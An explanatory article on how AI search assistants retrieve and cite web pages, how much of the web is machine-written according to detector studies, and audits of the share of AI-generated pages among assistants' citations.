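# AI search assistants that cite machine-written web pages

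## How a search-grounded assistant finds, reads and cites web pages

A search-grounded assistant answers a question by searching the web, reading some of what it finds and writing a reply with links to its sources. ChatGPT does this when it searches, as do Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents along with the question and writes its answer from them, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Language models write a growing share of the web, so an assistant may cite text that another model wrote, or that it wrote itself. Researchers have tried to find out how often that happens, whether search systems favour such text, how it affects the answers and which remedies work.

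How often people see these answers depends on which searches one counts. The broadest comparison is in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, a paper by Grossman, Liu and colleagues at SIGIR 2026, the main conference on information retrieval. On 7 and 8 December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries on Google, and 65.6% produced an AI Overview. That figure partly reflects the mix of queries, since complex questions from a Reddit forum produced an Overview 94.6% of the time and keyword searches for retail products only 17.4%. Grossman and colleagues consider the best estimate of ordinary use to be 51.5%, the rate for the 5,000 queries from a representative set of real users' searches.

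Trending topics are the main exception, at 8.1%. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery saw the same pattern in 55,393 trending queries from March and April 2026. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of them overall, but for 64.7% of those in question form. Two commercial trackers cited in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) put the rate across all queries at about 43% and 48%. In March 2025, Pew Research Center had found AI summaries on 18% of the searches it studied. The methods differ too much to calculate an exact growth rate, but the increase is clear enough. ChatGPT cites sources far less often. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*, 6.8% of American prompts in May 2026 led to an answer with citations, up from 1.6% eleven months earlier.

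An audience of that size is one reason to publish machine-written pages. Visits bring advertising money, and a small language model can write articles very cheaply. Other publishers want to promote something. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, mention brands that publish AI-written "best X" lists that rank themselves first, and describe people who plant pages to influence what assistants tell users.

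### From the question to a set of candidates

Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. In a step Google calls query fan-out, the model first writes several related queries, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT can also search in rounds. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT sends a search partner "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", reviews the results, and then sends a narrower query, "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a single drug.

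Synthetic text can gain an advantage as early as this step. The narrower a query is, the fewer pages answer it. In the extreme case, called a data void, so little reliable material exists that a few pages can determine the answer. A publisher with a language model can cheaply write one page for every variant of a question. Google treats this as spam when the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers, and says it is a poor long-term strategy anyway.

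Each query then goes to an index, a stored collection of pages that a crawler has already visited. To appear in Google's AI features, a page has to be in the Search index and eligible to be shown there with a snippet, and its owner must not have opted out. These conditions don't depend on who or what wrote the page, but they can exclude human writing. Grossman and colleagues list 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, that Gemini never cited even though they appeared repeatedly in both Google Search and AI Overviews. All of them block Google-Extended, the setting that governs whether Gemini may use a site's content. Their absence leaves more room for other publishers, including those of machine-written pages, who have good reason to let crawlers in.

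### How BM25 and a dense retriever score a page

An index holds far more pages than a language model could read for each question, so a component called a retriever picks out candidates with a quick score. The classic score is BM25, a formula from the 1990s. For each word in the query it multiplies the word's rarity by a measure of how often the word occurs in the page, and then it adds up the results:

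$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\,(1-b+b\,L/\bar{L})}$

Here $f$ is the number of times the query word $q$ occurs in page $D$, $L$ is the length of the page and $\bar{L}$ is the average page length in the index. Engineers choose the constants, commonly $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, and $b$ controls how heavily the formula penalises long pages. If $n$ of the $N$ pages in the index contain the word, its inverse document frequency (IDF) is $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$, which is large for rare words.

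Suppose two fifteen-word pages compete for the query "remove weeds without chemicals". A gardener wrote the first: "Dig dandelions out by the root after rain, and leave the spray in the shed." A model wrote the second: "How to remove weeds without chemicals: remove weeds by hand, with mulch or boiling water." The index holds 1,000 pages averaging fifteen words. "Remove" occurs on 200 of them, "weeds" on 100 and "chemicals" on 50, and the engine ignores "without" as too common. The IDFs are about 1.6, 2.3 and 3.0. On a page of average length, a word that occurs once scores exactly its IDF. A word that occurs twice scores 1.375 times its IDF, because the formula adds less for each repetition. The model's page therefore scores 1.375 × 1.6 + 1.375 × 2.3 + 3.0, or about 8.4. The gardener's page answers the question but scores zero because it shares no words with the query.

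A dense retriever would find the gardener's page. It uses a neural network to turn the query and every page into vectors, lists of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common score is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. In a simplified example with two entries, the first could stand for getting rid of weeds and the second for avoiding chemicals, though single entries in real vectors rarely have such a readable meaning. If the query and the model's page are both (0.8, 0.6) and the gardener's page is (0.6, 0.8), the model's page still comes first, but only narrowly, with a score of 1.00 against 0.96. Google tells website owners that its systems understand synonyms and general meanings, so their pages need not cover every wording of a query.

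BM25 ranks text higher when it is written to fit the query, and a language model can produce such text on demand. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, told a model to write synthetic articles this way, using rare keywords they had extracted from real pages on the same subject. Dense retrieval removes much of the keyword advantage but may introduce another, because a neural retriever could respond to the style of machine-written text as well as its meaning. The toy example cannot show whether this happens, since its two pages differ in both content and authorship.

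### Ranking, reading and citing

A ranker then orders the candidates using slower methods that can take more into account. It may use another language model to compare each page with the query, or add information about the site's reputation. Google says it requires supporting sources to be more reliable for queries about topics such as health and money. An unknown site full of machine-written articles would probably fall in the ranking at this stage.

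Grossman and colleagues found that the top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular domains for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google results, but for only 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The evidence on credibility is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the news domains cited in Overviews scored higher for credibility than those in the ordinary results beside them. Grossman and colleagues, who looked at questions about American politicians and used a different rating service, found the Overviews' sources slightly worse. Neither comparison tested whether the pages were machine-written, and an obscure site may well be the work of one knowledgeable person.

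The assistant then reads the highest-ranked pages, often only as extracts. This probably suits machine-written text, because language models tend to give the answer in one plain sentence unless asked to do otherwise, and a page like that loses little when software cuts it down. An extract from a page that develops its answer over several paragraphs may leave out the main point.

Last, the model writes the answer and attaches links. It can still leave out a page that reached this stage, including a weak one. A linked page does not always support the sentence beside it. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited. They judged 11.0% unsupported. The cited text contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text they could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. (The parts add up to more than 11.0% because of rounding.) Support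 for a claim had little to do with source quality, which suggests that better sources alone would not fix the problem.

Synthetic text can gain or lose share at several points, so it is hard to tell from a single percentage where the change occurred. Yu and colleagues use three percentages. The pool share is the fraction of synthetic documents among all the candidates, the exposure share is the fraction among the top ten results, and the citation share is the fraction among the documents that the answer cites. These shares measure only how common synthetic documents are, not how good they are, although Yu and colleagues call them "contamination rates".

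Suppose the lawn question has 100 candidate pages, and models wrote 30 of them. Four of those make the top ten, and the answer cites five pages, three of them synthetic. The pool share is 30%, the exposure share 40% and the citation share 60%. Retrieval and ranking raised the synthetic share a little, and the model that wrote the answer raised it more. With numbers this small, the increases could also be chance, so experiments repeat the exercise over many queries. Outsiders who study a commercial assistant can usually count only the citations, because they can't see the candidate pages. A citation share of 60% could therefore mean that the assistant disproportionately selects synthetic pages or that most of the candidates were synthetic.

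### Machine-written, false and derived pages

None of the three shares measures whether an answer is wrong. People who worry about synthetic sources are often concerned that a model wrote a page, that the page is false, or that it only repeats other pages cited in the same answer. A page can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A machine-written page can be true and add information that no other page contains. For example, a garden centre might time how quickly twenty grass mixes sprout and have a language model write up the measurements accurately. Allaham and Diakopoulos likewise accept that AI-generated content is not necessarily low quality.

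Grossman and colleagues describe a real case in which an AI search assistant cited a false page. Some hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to fight, Google's AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Nothing in the case suggests that a model wrote the post, and the joke was not copied from the other cited pages, since they didn't contain it.

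A derived page can be honest human work, such as a faithful summary of two good guides to lawn care. If an assistant cites the summary along with both guides, the reader sees three sources in agreement when there are only two. Circular citation occurs when sources that seem to confirm one another all go back to a single origin.

Yu and colleagues built two sets of synthetic articles that combine these properties differently. For the first, a model merged real web pages into new articles. These were machine-written and derived, but a second model judged them correct more often than the originals. For the second, a model wrote articles without looking at the real pages and then replaced facts with plausible errors, so these were machine-written and often false but not derived. An AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates from wording alone whether a model wrote a text, would address only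 the fact that a model wrote both sets.

### How this differs from model collapse

A better-known worry about machine-written text is model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on the output of earlier models. Yu and colleagues coined the term "retrieval collapse" to distinguish the problem in search from model collapse. Model collapse changes the model itself during training, and a page can contribute to it only if a developer includes that page in the data for a new model. In search, the model stays the same but receives different documents, so a page can affect answers as soon as a retriever can find it. For example, Google's Overview stated that Paul had won a fight that had not yet begun. Removing a page can work just as fast, because later searches no longer return it once the search engine drops it. A model that trained on the page may keep what it learned until its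 developer retrains or replaces it.

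## Counting machine-written pages: the Pew study of 2026

Outsiders can't see the candidate pages behind an assistant's answer, but they can estimate how much of the web as a whole is machine-written. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) analyzed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies part of the public web roughly once a month. The researchers drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots taken from January 2021 to July 2026. They ran the text of each page through Open Pangram, a free AI-text detector from the company Pangram.

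In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of the pages showed what Pew Research Center calls significant signs of AI authorship. In snapshots from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the figure was about 1%, and most of that is probably error, since few people used a model to write web pages then. Among the July pages with a publication date after the launch, the share was 35%.

The share of pages flagged as machine-written varied widely by type of site. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages, 4.59% of .org pages, 1.03% of .edu pages and 0.76% of .gov pages. The .gov figure is uncertain because the samples included only 669 such pages, of which the detector flagged about five. The .com figure is based on 41,116 pages and has risen in every half-year since 2022.

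Common Crawl collects only open pages, so the count probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins and may leave out a good deal of professional human writing.

### How an AI-text detector works

Open Pangram is a supervised classifier. Its developers further trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on texts labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-written. It gives each new text a score from 0, for fully human, to 1, for fully AI-written. Pew Research Center found that the frequency of em dashes on web pages roughly doubled between early 2023 and early 2026, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, but people use em dashes too, so no single habit of style is enough to identify AI writing. A classifier combines many weak signals of this kind, including patterns that a reader would not notice.

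Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable the text is, usually as perplexity:

$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives word $i$ after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, and at one in twenty it would be 20. Models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text. But an unusual subject raises perplexity whether a person or a model wrote the text. Binoculars, a free detector, therefore compares the text's perplexity with a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions for the same passage are according to another model's probabilities.

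Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested both detectors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. On one large collection of fully machine-written English text, each caught about 72%. On texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%. Results also vary between test collections. Across the nineteen evaluations in *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper about detecting AI-generated ideas, Open Pangram caught 82% of machine-written documents on average and the commercial Pangram 4 caught 97%. In one of those evaluations, Open Pangram caught none of the 200 documents that had gone through a "humanizing" step meant to disguise their origin.

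Pew Research Center set the cut-off for counting a page as machine-written at 0.2, because this brought its totals close to those of Pangram 3.3, a commercial version of the detector. That is low compared with the thresholds in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), where scores from the same detector count as human below 0.16, as AI-edited up to 0.63 and as AI-generated only above that. Pew's 10% therefore includes AI-assisted pages, such as those that a person wrote and a model then reworked, but it probably leaves out most pages that a model only lightly corrected. In the tests in *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detectors for scientific text, the open model caught 65% of passages that AI had heavily polished, but only 8% to 13% of those it had lightly polished.

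Even a good detector can be wrong about a particular page. When the Pew researchers also ran 62,370 of their pages through Pangram 3.3, the two versions agreed on 96% of them. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most pages are human-written and both versions usually classify them that way. Two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The totals are more reliable than the individual verdicts, since a page that only one version flags can offset a page that only the other flags.

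### Why all pages and new pages give different figures

The 10% is the share of machine-written pages among all the pages that the crawler collected in July 2026, whatever their age. The 35% is the share among only the pages added since a certain date. The first figure therefore also covers older pages, such as one from 2015 that is still online, which a chatbot could have written only if someone later replaced the text.

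Suppose an archive starts with no machine-written pages, new pages replace a fifth of it every year, and models write half of the new ones. After one year, the machine-written share of the archive is 10%. After two years it is 18%, with 8 points from the surviving four-fifths of the archive and 10 from the second year's pages. After three years it is about 24%, although models wrote half of the new pages every year.

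The figure for new pages matters more when an assistant is asked about something recent, such as last week's election, because the answer has to come from new pages. An answer about how to prune a pear tree can draw on twenty years of gardening sites, so the figure for all pages is the better guide there.

The flow of new pages is harder to measure, because only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew Research Center's samples had a publication date in their code. That leaves at most about 1,500 dated pages in the July 2026 sample, and fewer after older pages are excluded. Pew also warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web. News stories and blog posts usually carry a date, while shop listings and homepages often don't.

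If the detector flags 35% of all new pages and 1% of old ones, new pages must make up just over a quarter of the sample for the total to be 10%. That share looks low more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, though nobody knows the true proportion. If new pages make up half of the sample, the detector must have flagged only about 19% of them, and undated new pages must contain much less machine writing than dated ones. Dates can also be misleading. An article from 2019 may keep its date after a model has rewritten it, and an old article may get a new date when a site republishes it.

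### Two other counts of new writing

The search marketing firm Graphite arrived at a higher figure. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. The share that was mainly machine-written reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, and it has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers held back from publishing more because such articles do poorly in search.

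Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, used a different archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% were machine-written or AI-assisted. Root-Nation's news report on the paper, *Is the Dead Internet Theory becoming a reality?*, gives the fully generated share as 17.6%.

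| | Pew Research Center | Graphite | Dolezal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they sampled | Any English page in Common Crawl | Dated articles and listicles of at least 100 words | One page per website, at its first capture |
| Text they tested | Body text of the page | The article | Longest paragraph, if it had at least 100 words |
| Detector | Open Pangram | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Pangram v3 |
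| What counts | Score of 0.2 or more | Mostly AI text, or a "mixed" or "AI" verdict from GPTZero | AI-generated or AI-assisted |
| Latest result | 10% of all pages; 35% of dated new ones | 50% of new articles | 35% of new websites |

Page type probably explains most of the gap between Pew's overall figure and Graphite's. As Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* notes, Pew's sample includes forums, homepages and category pages, and people have less reason to use a model for these than for articles. Even the pages with dates in Pew's sample are not necessarily articles.

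Dolezal and colleagues come closer to counting websites than pages, so a plumber's five-page site has the same weight as a newspaper with a million articles. This skews the result towards small sites. Their definition of "new" skews it the other way, since a page may have been online for years before the Internet Archive first saved it. The match between their 35% and Pew's is therefore partly luck. Their figure also describes the middle of 2025, while Pew's covers dated pages from the whole time since ChatGPT's launch, including the early months when models wrote much less of the web.

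Results depend heavily on how a study treats AI-assisted text, and the figures for such text are hard to reconcile. About half of the websites that Dolezal and colleagues counted were assisted rather than fully generated, but Graphite found assisted text in only 1.9% of its articles when it ran a Pangram detector on them. The detector may score whole articles and single paragraphs differently, and Pangram may have changed its categories between versions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the combined totals are safer to rely on than any split between generated and assisted pages.

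Changing only the detector can move a total by several points. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled only 402 AI-written. Graphite averages the results of three detectors so that it depends less on any one of them.

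Dolezal and colleagues also compared the meanings of the texts in pairs, using vectors as a dense retriever does. The machine-written and AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another than the human-written sites were, and months with more AI text had less varied content overall. Five citations from an assistant could therefore cover a narrower range of content than they used to.

The study found no rise in false statements. A model extracted factual claims from the sites, human fact-checkers checked them, and the share of claims refuted each month was not significantly related to the amount of AI text that month. This is weak evidence that accuracy has held steady. The 50 fact-checkers each checked five articles, so the sample was at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. The test also compared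 months, so it can't show whether a machine-written page is more or less accurate than a human-written page on the same subject.

### Correcting a count for detector errors

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human pages, and the fraction of human pages that it flags is its false positive rate, $f$. It also misses some machine-written pages, and the fraction that it catches is its sensitivity, $s$. If the true machine-written share is $p$, the observed share $q$ is

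$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$

Solving for $p$ gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$

The detector flagged 10% of pages in Pew's study. It also flagged 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which serves here as its false positive rate. If it catches 70% of machine-written pages, the corrected share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or about 13%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, models would have written 1,304. The detector would catch 913 of those and wrongly flag 87 of the 8,696 human pages, giving the 1,000 flagged pages that Pew observed.

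The estimate depends heavily on the two error rates. With a sensitivity of 50% it would be 18%, and with a false positive rate of 4.5% it would be 8%. The 70% sensitivity is a guess for Pew's purposes, since it comes from tests on fully machine-written text with a different cut-off. False positives matter most where machine writing is rare. Pew's detector flagged 0.76% of .gov pages, which is less than the general false positive rate of 1%, so the formula gives an impossible negative share. A sensible estimate for .gov needs a false positive rate from old .gov pages, which in Pew's data is between 0.2% and 0.4%.

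Misses matter more for Graphite. The firm measured both kinds of error at below 2% on average for each detector, so correcting for them changes almost nothing. But it measured misses on unedited articles that three recent models had just written from a summary. If the detectors caught only 80% of the machine-written articles that people publish, the true share would be about 62% instead of 50%. The true share could also have kept rising since early 2025, even though the observed share levelled off, if machine-written text became harder to detect.

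Visokay and colleagues applied the correction to a much larger count of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimated false positives from snapshots before 2022, separately by language, page length and type of site. At their cut-off, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 English pages. These were almost certainly mistakes, because the stronger Pangram 4 flagged only two pages in a sample of 20,100 from before 2022. The team estimated sensitivity from test collections, leaving out texts from the collection Pangram had used to train the detector. Including those texts would have raised the apparent sensitivity from about 72% to 90% and made the final estimate about a fifth too low.

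Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of all pages in August 2026 were machine-written or AI-edited. Among English-only pages the share was 32.8%, far above Pew's 10%, although both teams used the same archive and the same detector. Correcting for detector errors can't explain most of that gap, because with a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, the detector must have flagged about 27% of the pages to produce an estimate of 32.8%. One likely reason for the gap is that Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded about two-fifths of the archive. Their false positive rate on old pages also suggests that they used a looser cut-off than Pew. They also removed menus and other standard page elements before running the detector, which may have made machine-written passages easier to recognise. How much each of these contributed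 is unknown. Assistants need text they can use in an answer, so a count of pages with a reasonable amount of text is probably the better guide to what they may retrieve. Both teams found the same order among domains, with .com far ahead of .edu and .gov.

The larger count also casts doubt on Graphite's plateau as a description of the whole web. If the machine-written share of new pages is flat, the share of all pages should grow more slowly each year, as in the archive example above, where it rises by 10 points in the first year, 8 in the second and about 6 in the third. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up instead, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. The share of new pages was still rising in 2023 and 2024, which complicates the comparison but doesn't easily explain a near doubling.

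The two findings can both be right if most of the recent growth has come from pages that aren't articles. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. The two lowest-ranked groups, which hold 70.5% of the pages, produced 78.8% of the increase since 2021. They are mostly the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a roofing contractor in France and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Many of their pages would not have been in Graphite's sample.

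In the least-linked group, 27.5% of pages were machine-written or AI-edited, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked group. A search engine that favours well-linked sites would therefore tend to show a smaller share of machine-written text than the web as a whole contains. AI Overviews and Gemini draw less on popular domains than ordinary Google results do, so they may show more of it.

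## Auditing what four AI search engines cite

To find out how much machine-written text assistants use, Allaham and Diakopoulos, of Northwestern University, put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, collected the pages they cited and ran a detector on those pages. Of the cited pages they could read, they classified about 16% as machine-written. This is more than the 10% that Pew Research Center found across the web and less than the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English pages, so it doesn't yet show whether assistants favour such pages or avoid them.

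### 712 questions and 26,266 pages

The questions on health (257) and politics (175) came from Search Arena, a public collection of real conversations from the spring of 2025 with AI assistants that search the web. Allaham and Diakopoulos kept only English questions relevant to the United States. One person asked whether children should get their second measles vaccine early during an outbreak. Search Arena's only environmental questions were about the weather, so the researchers took 280 questions from ClimateQ&A, a chatbot that answers from scientific reports. These were from 2023, and people may ask a specialist climate tool different questions than they ask ChatGPT.

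A script entered each question on the four assistants' websites, as a user would, and copied the list of sources. It also switched on ChatGPT's web search, though many users let ChatGPT decide when to search. The ChatGPT results therefore include some questions for which an ordinary user might have seen no citations. Forcing a search can also change the answer. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* examined questions that never make ChatGPT search on its own, and found that forcing a search changed how often the answers mentioned a given name by 20 percentage points on average.

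The assistants cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers' script could extract text from 19,154 of them (72.9%). The rest included PDFs, videos, images, and pages that were inaccessible or no longer existed. Pangram's commercial detector labelled 2,916 of the readable pages "highly likely" to be AI-generated and 140 "likely", for a total of 3,056, or 16% of the readable pages. The researchers left out 283 pages labelled "possibly" AI because they couldn't tell whether the label meant mixed authorship or low confidence. They checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement about the use of AI, so readers who click on such a source probably won't learn how it was written.

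### Rates for each assistant

Allaham and Diakopoulos put the machine-written share at 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These rates are not comparable with the overall 16% because they have a different denominator. ChatGPT's 7.3% is its 765 flagged pages divided by all 10,453 pages it cited, including those the script couldn't read. The other three rates must also include most of the unread pages, because the four denominators add up to about 26,600 pages, far more than the script read, and the assistants cited few of the same pages. This calculation treats all the unread pages as human-written, but nobody knows how many were machine-written.

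The table shows what the rates would be among readable pages if the script could read 72.9% of each assistant's citations. The readable share surely varies by assistant, since one may cite more videos or PDFs than another.

| | Pages cited | Pages flagged | Published rate | Estimated rate among readable pages | Flagged pages per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% | 37% | 2.3 |
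| Gemini | 5,637 | 782 | 14.7% | 19% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 5,168 | 472 | 9.4% | 13% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% | 10% | 1.1 |

(The paper's main text has the page totals for Gemini and Perplexity the other way round. The table follows the appendix, because the smaller total would give Gemini a rate of at least 15.1%.)

The last column, flagged pages per question, doesn't depend on the total number of pages cited. ChatGPT's rate was half of Gemini's, but it cited nearly twice as many pages, so the two cited about the same number of flagged pages per question. Copilot is much higher on both measures.

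The counts of flagged pages add up to 3,633, which is 577 more than the number of different pages the detector flagged. Pages cited by several assistants could explain the difference, but the whole data set contains only about 1,000 such repeats, and it would be strange if more than half of them were machine-written. Either the assistants overlap much more in the machine-written pages they cite than in other pages, or the researchers counted some pages twice.

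The paper is also inconsistent about topics. In the introduction, Allaham and Diakopoulos say the environment has the highest machine-written share, but their results give 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. The environment has the most flagged pages, 1,633 against 1,408 for health, because answers on that topic cite more pages. Health probably ranks first by share, but the exact percentages are doubtful because they too include the unread pages and the possible double counting.

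### Most flagged pages come from rarely cited domains

The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos report that these domains account for only 2.9% of the flagged pages. That figure is slightly too low, because the paper's own list of domains shows 132 flagged pages on just four of the 25, which alone make up 4.3% of all flagged pages. The top 25's share of flagged pages is still much smaller than their share of citations. Of the 6,258 domains with readable pages, 1,754 had at least one flagged page, and two-thirds of those had exactly one.

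The 35 domains with the most flagged pages supplied about a quarter of the total, so a blocklist of the worst domains would help only a little. The detector flagged every page it checked from 22 of them, including 62 pages from iere.org and 41 from biologyinsights.com. The list slightly understates the concentration because it counts subdomains as separate sites. Five entries are subdomains of sustainability-directory.com, and the detector flagged all 99 pages it checked from them, more than from any other site.

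The rest of the list is more mixed. The detector flagged 35 of 78 pages from the Times of India, 61 of 520 from Reddit and 15 of 1,180 from Wikipedia. It also flagged 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The paper counts it as a government source, but most of its articles come from outside researchers, some of whom presumably used a model to help write up real experiments. A flagged page on PubMed Central is very different from one on factually.co, a site that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and that Copilot often cited on politics.

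### The detector and 105 articles from AI news sites

Before the audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts, and neither made a mistake. The test was easy because the researchers had produced the machine-written texts with a one-line prompt, whereas people who publish such text may edit it or ask for a particular style.

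The researchers then tested the detectors under more realistic conditions. They drew fifteen recent articles from each of seven sites that a journalist had identified as publishers of AI-generated news. Pangram labelled 58 of the 105 articles AI-generated, 17 mixed and 30 human. After the researchers used its confidence scores to reassign the mixed articles, 72 counted as AI and 33 as human. If all 105 were machine-written, Pangram missed 33 of them (31.4%) and GPTZero missed 32. The researchers chose Pangram for the audit because they wanted a lower bound, but a difference of one article is too small to justify the choice.

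If Pangram misses 31.4% of machine-written articles and has almost no false positives, the correction formula from the previous section raises the 16% share to about 23%. But the true miss rate may be lower, because a site known for AI-generated news can also carry human articles, such as ones copied from another outlet. The two detectors disagreed on 19 articles, and the totals imply that both classified 23 as human. If those 23 were human-written, Pangram missed only 10 of 82 machine-written articles, or 12%, and the corrected share is 18%.

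The miss rate could also be higher than 31.4%. The test counted most mixed articles as AI, but the audit dropped pages labelled "possibly" AI. If none of the mixed articles had counted as AI, Pangram would have missed 45%, and the corrected share would be 29%. All of these estimates are based on seven news sites, and detectors may perform differently on health advice or climate explainers. It seems safe to treat 16% as a minimum for these questions, but not to pick a specific higher number.

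### Audits of AI Overviews

Lambert, who directs marketing and sales at the detection company Originality.ai, describes a larger audit in *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*. It covers 29,000 real search queries on health, finance, law and politics, topics Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" because bad information about them can do serious harm. The company's detector classified 10.4% of the cited pages as AI-generated and 74.4% as human, and could not classify the other 15.2%. Of the pages it could classify, 12.3% were classified as AI-generated. Originality.ai has an interest in a high figure because it sells the detector, but its figure is lower than the academic one. Differences in the assistants, questions and detectors could explain the gap.

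The search marketing company Ahrefs reported very different results in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* (Ong, 2025). Ong took the top three citations from a million results pages and tested the 500,000 cited pages that were already in the company's database. The detector, which is part of a product that Ahrefs sells, classified 8.6% as purely human, 3.6% as purely AI and 87.8% as a mix. Ong calls the 87.8% "at least AI-assisted", but that phrase should also cover the purely AI pages, bringing the total to 91.4%.

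The 91.4% figure depends almost entirely on the threshold. A page counted as mixed if the detector attributed as little as 1% of its text to AI, and more than half of all cited pages scored between 1% and 40%. The share falls to 36.2% if only pages with more than 40% AI text count, and to 11.5%, close to Originality.ai's figure, if only those with more than 70% count. A detector that examines a page in pieces is also more likely to flag some AI text on a long page, even if a person wrote all of it. The 91.4% is therefore poor evidence that people used AI on nine in ten of these pages.

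### ChatGPT's citations in 2025 and 2026

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* used data from 2025 and found that people had written 82% of the articles that ChatGPT cited. The other 18% were machine-written, and the figures for Perplexity were the same. A year later, two of the researchers behind that study published much higher numbers. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's references in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. (The paper is mainly about simulations in which models retrieve their own writing.)

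The 18% and 43% figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the share rose by that much in a year. The 2025 study included only articles and listicles, used a detector from the company Surfer, and counted an article as AI-generated if more than half of its text appeared to be. Druck and Smith used GPTZero and counted its "mixed" verdicts as AI. Their questions were different too. Of about 1,000, 843 asked for a comparison of products, places or other named things, as in "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" Marketers often target such questions. In January the machine-written share was 41.1% for comparison questions but only 20.6%, close to the 18% of 2025, for more general ones, such as how to improve one's personal branding.

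The rise between January and June 2026 is better evidence of a trend, because Druck and Smith collected new references for the same questions. The share rose to 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for general ones. Still, these are only two points in time, and ChatGPT's search system may have changed between them.

Graphite sells search marketing, including advice on how to appear in AI answers. Either result could help its business. A low share of machine-written pages among the citations supports the case for paying people to write, while a high share suggests that competition for citations is increasing.

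### Why a citation share can't show a preference

To find out whether an assistant favours machine-written pages, one has to compare the pages it cited with the pages it could have cited. Let $\pi$ be the machine-written share of the candidates and $c$ the machine-written share of the citations. If the assistant cites a machine-written candidate with probability $a$ and a human-written one with probability $h$, then

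$\frac{a}{h}=\frac{c/(1-c)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$

A ratio of 1 means that the assistant cites machine-written and human-written pages at the same rate. In the lawn example from the first section, the assistant cited 3 of 30 machine-written pages (10%) and 2 of 70 human-written ones (about 2.9%), so the ratio is 3.5.

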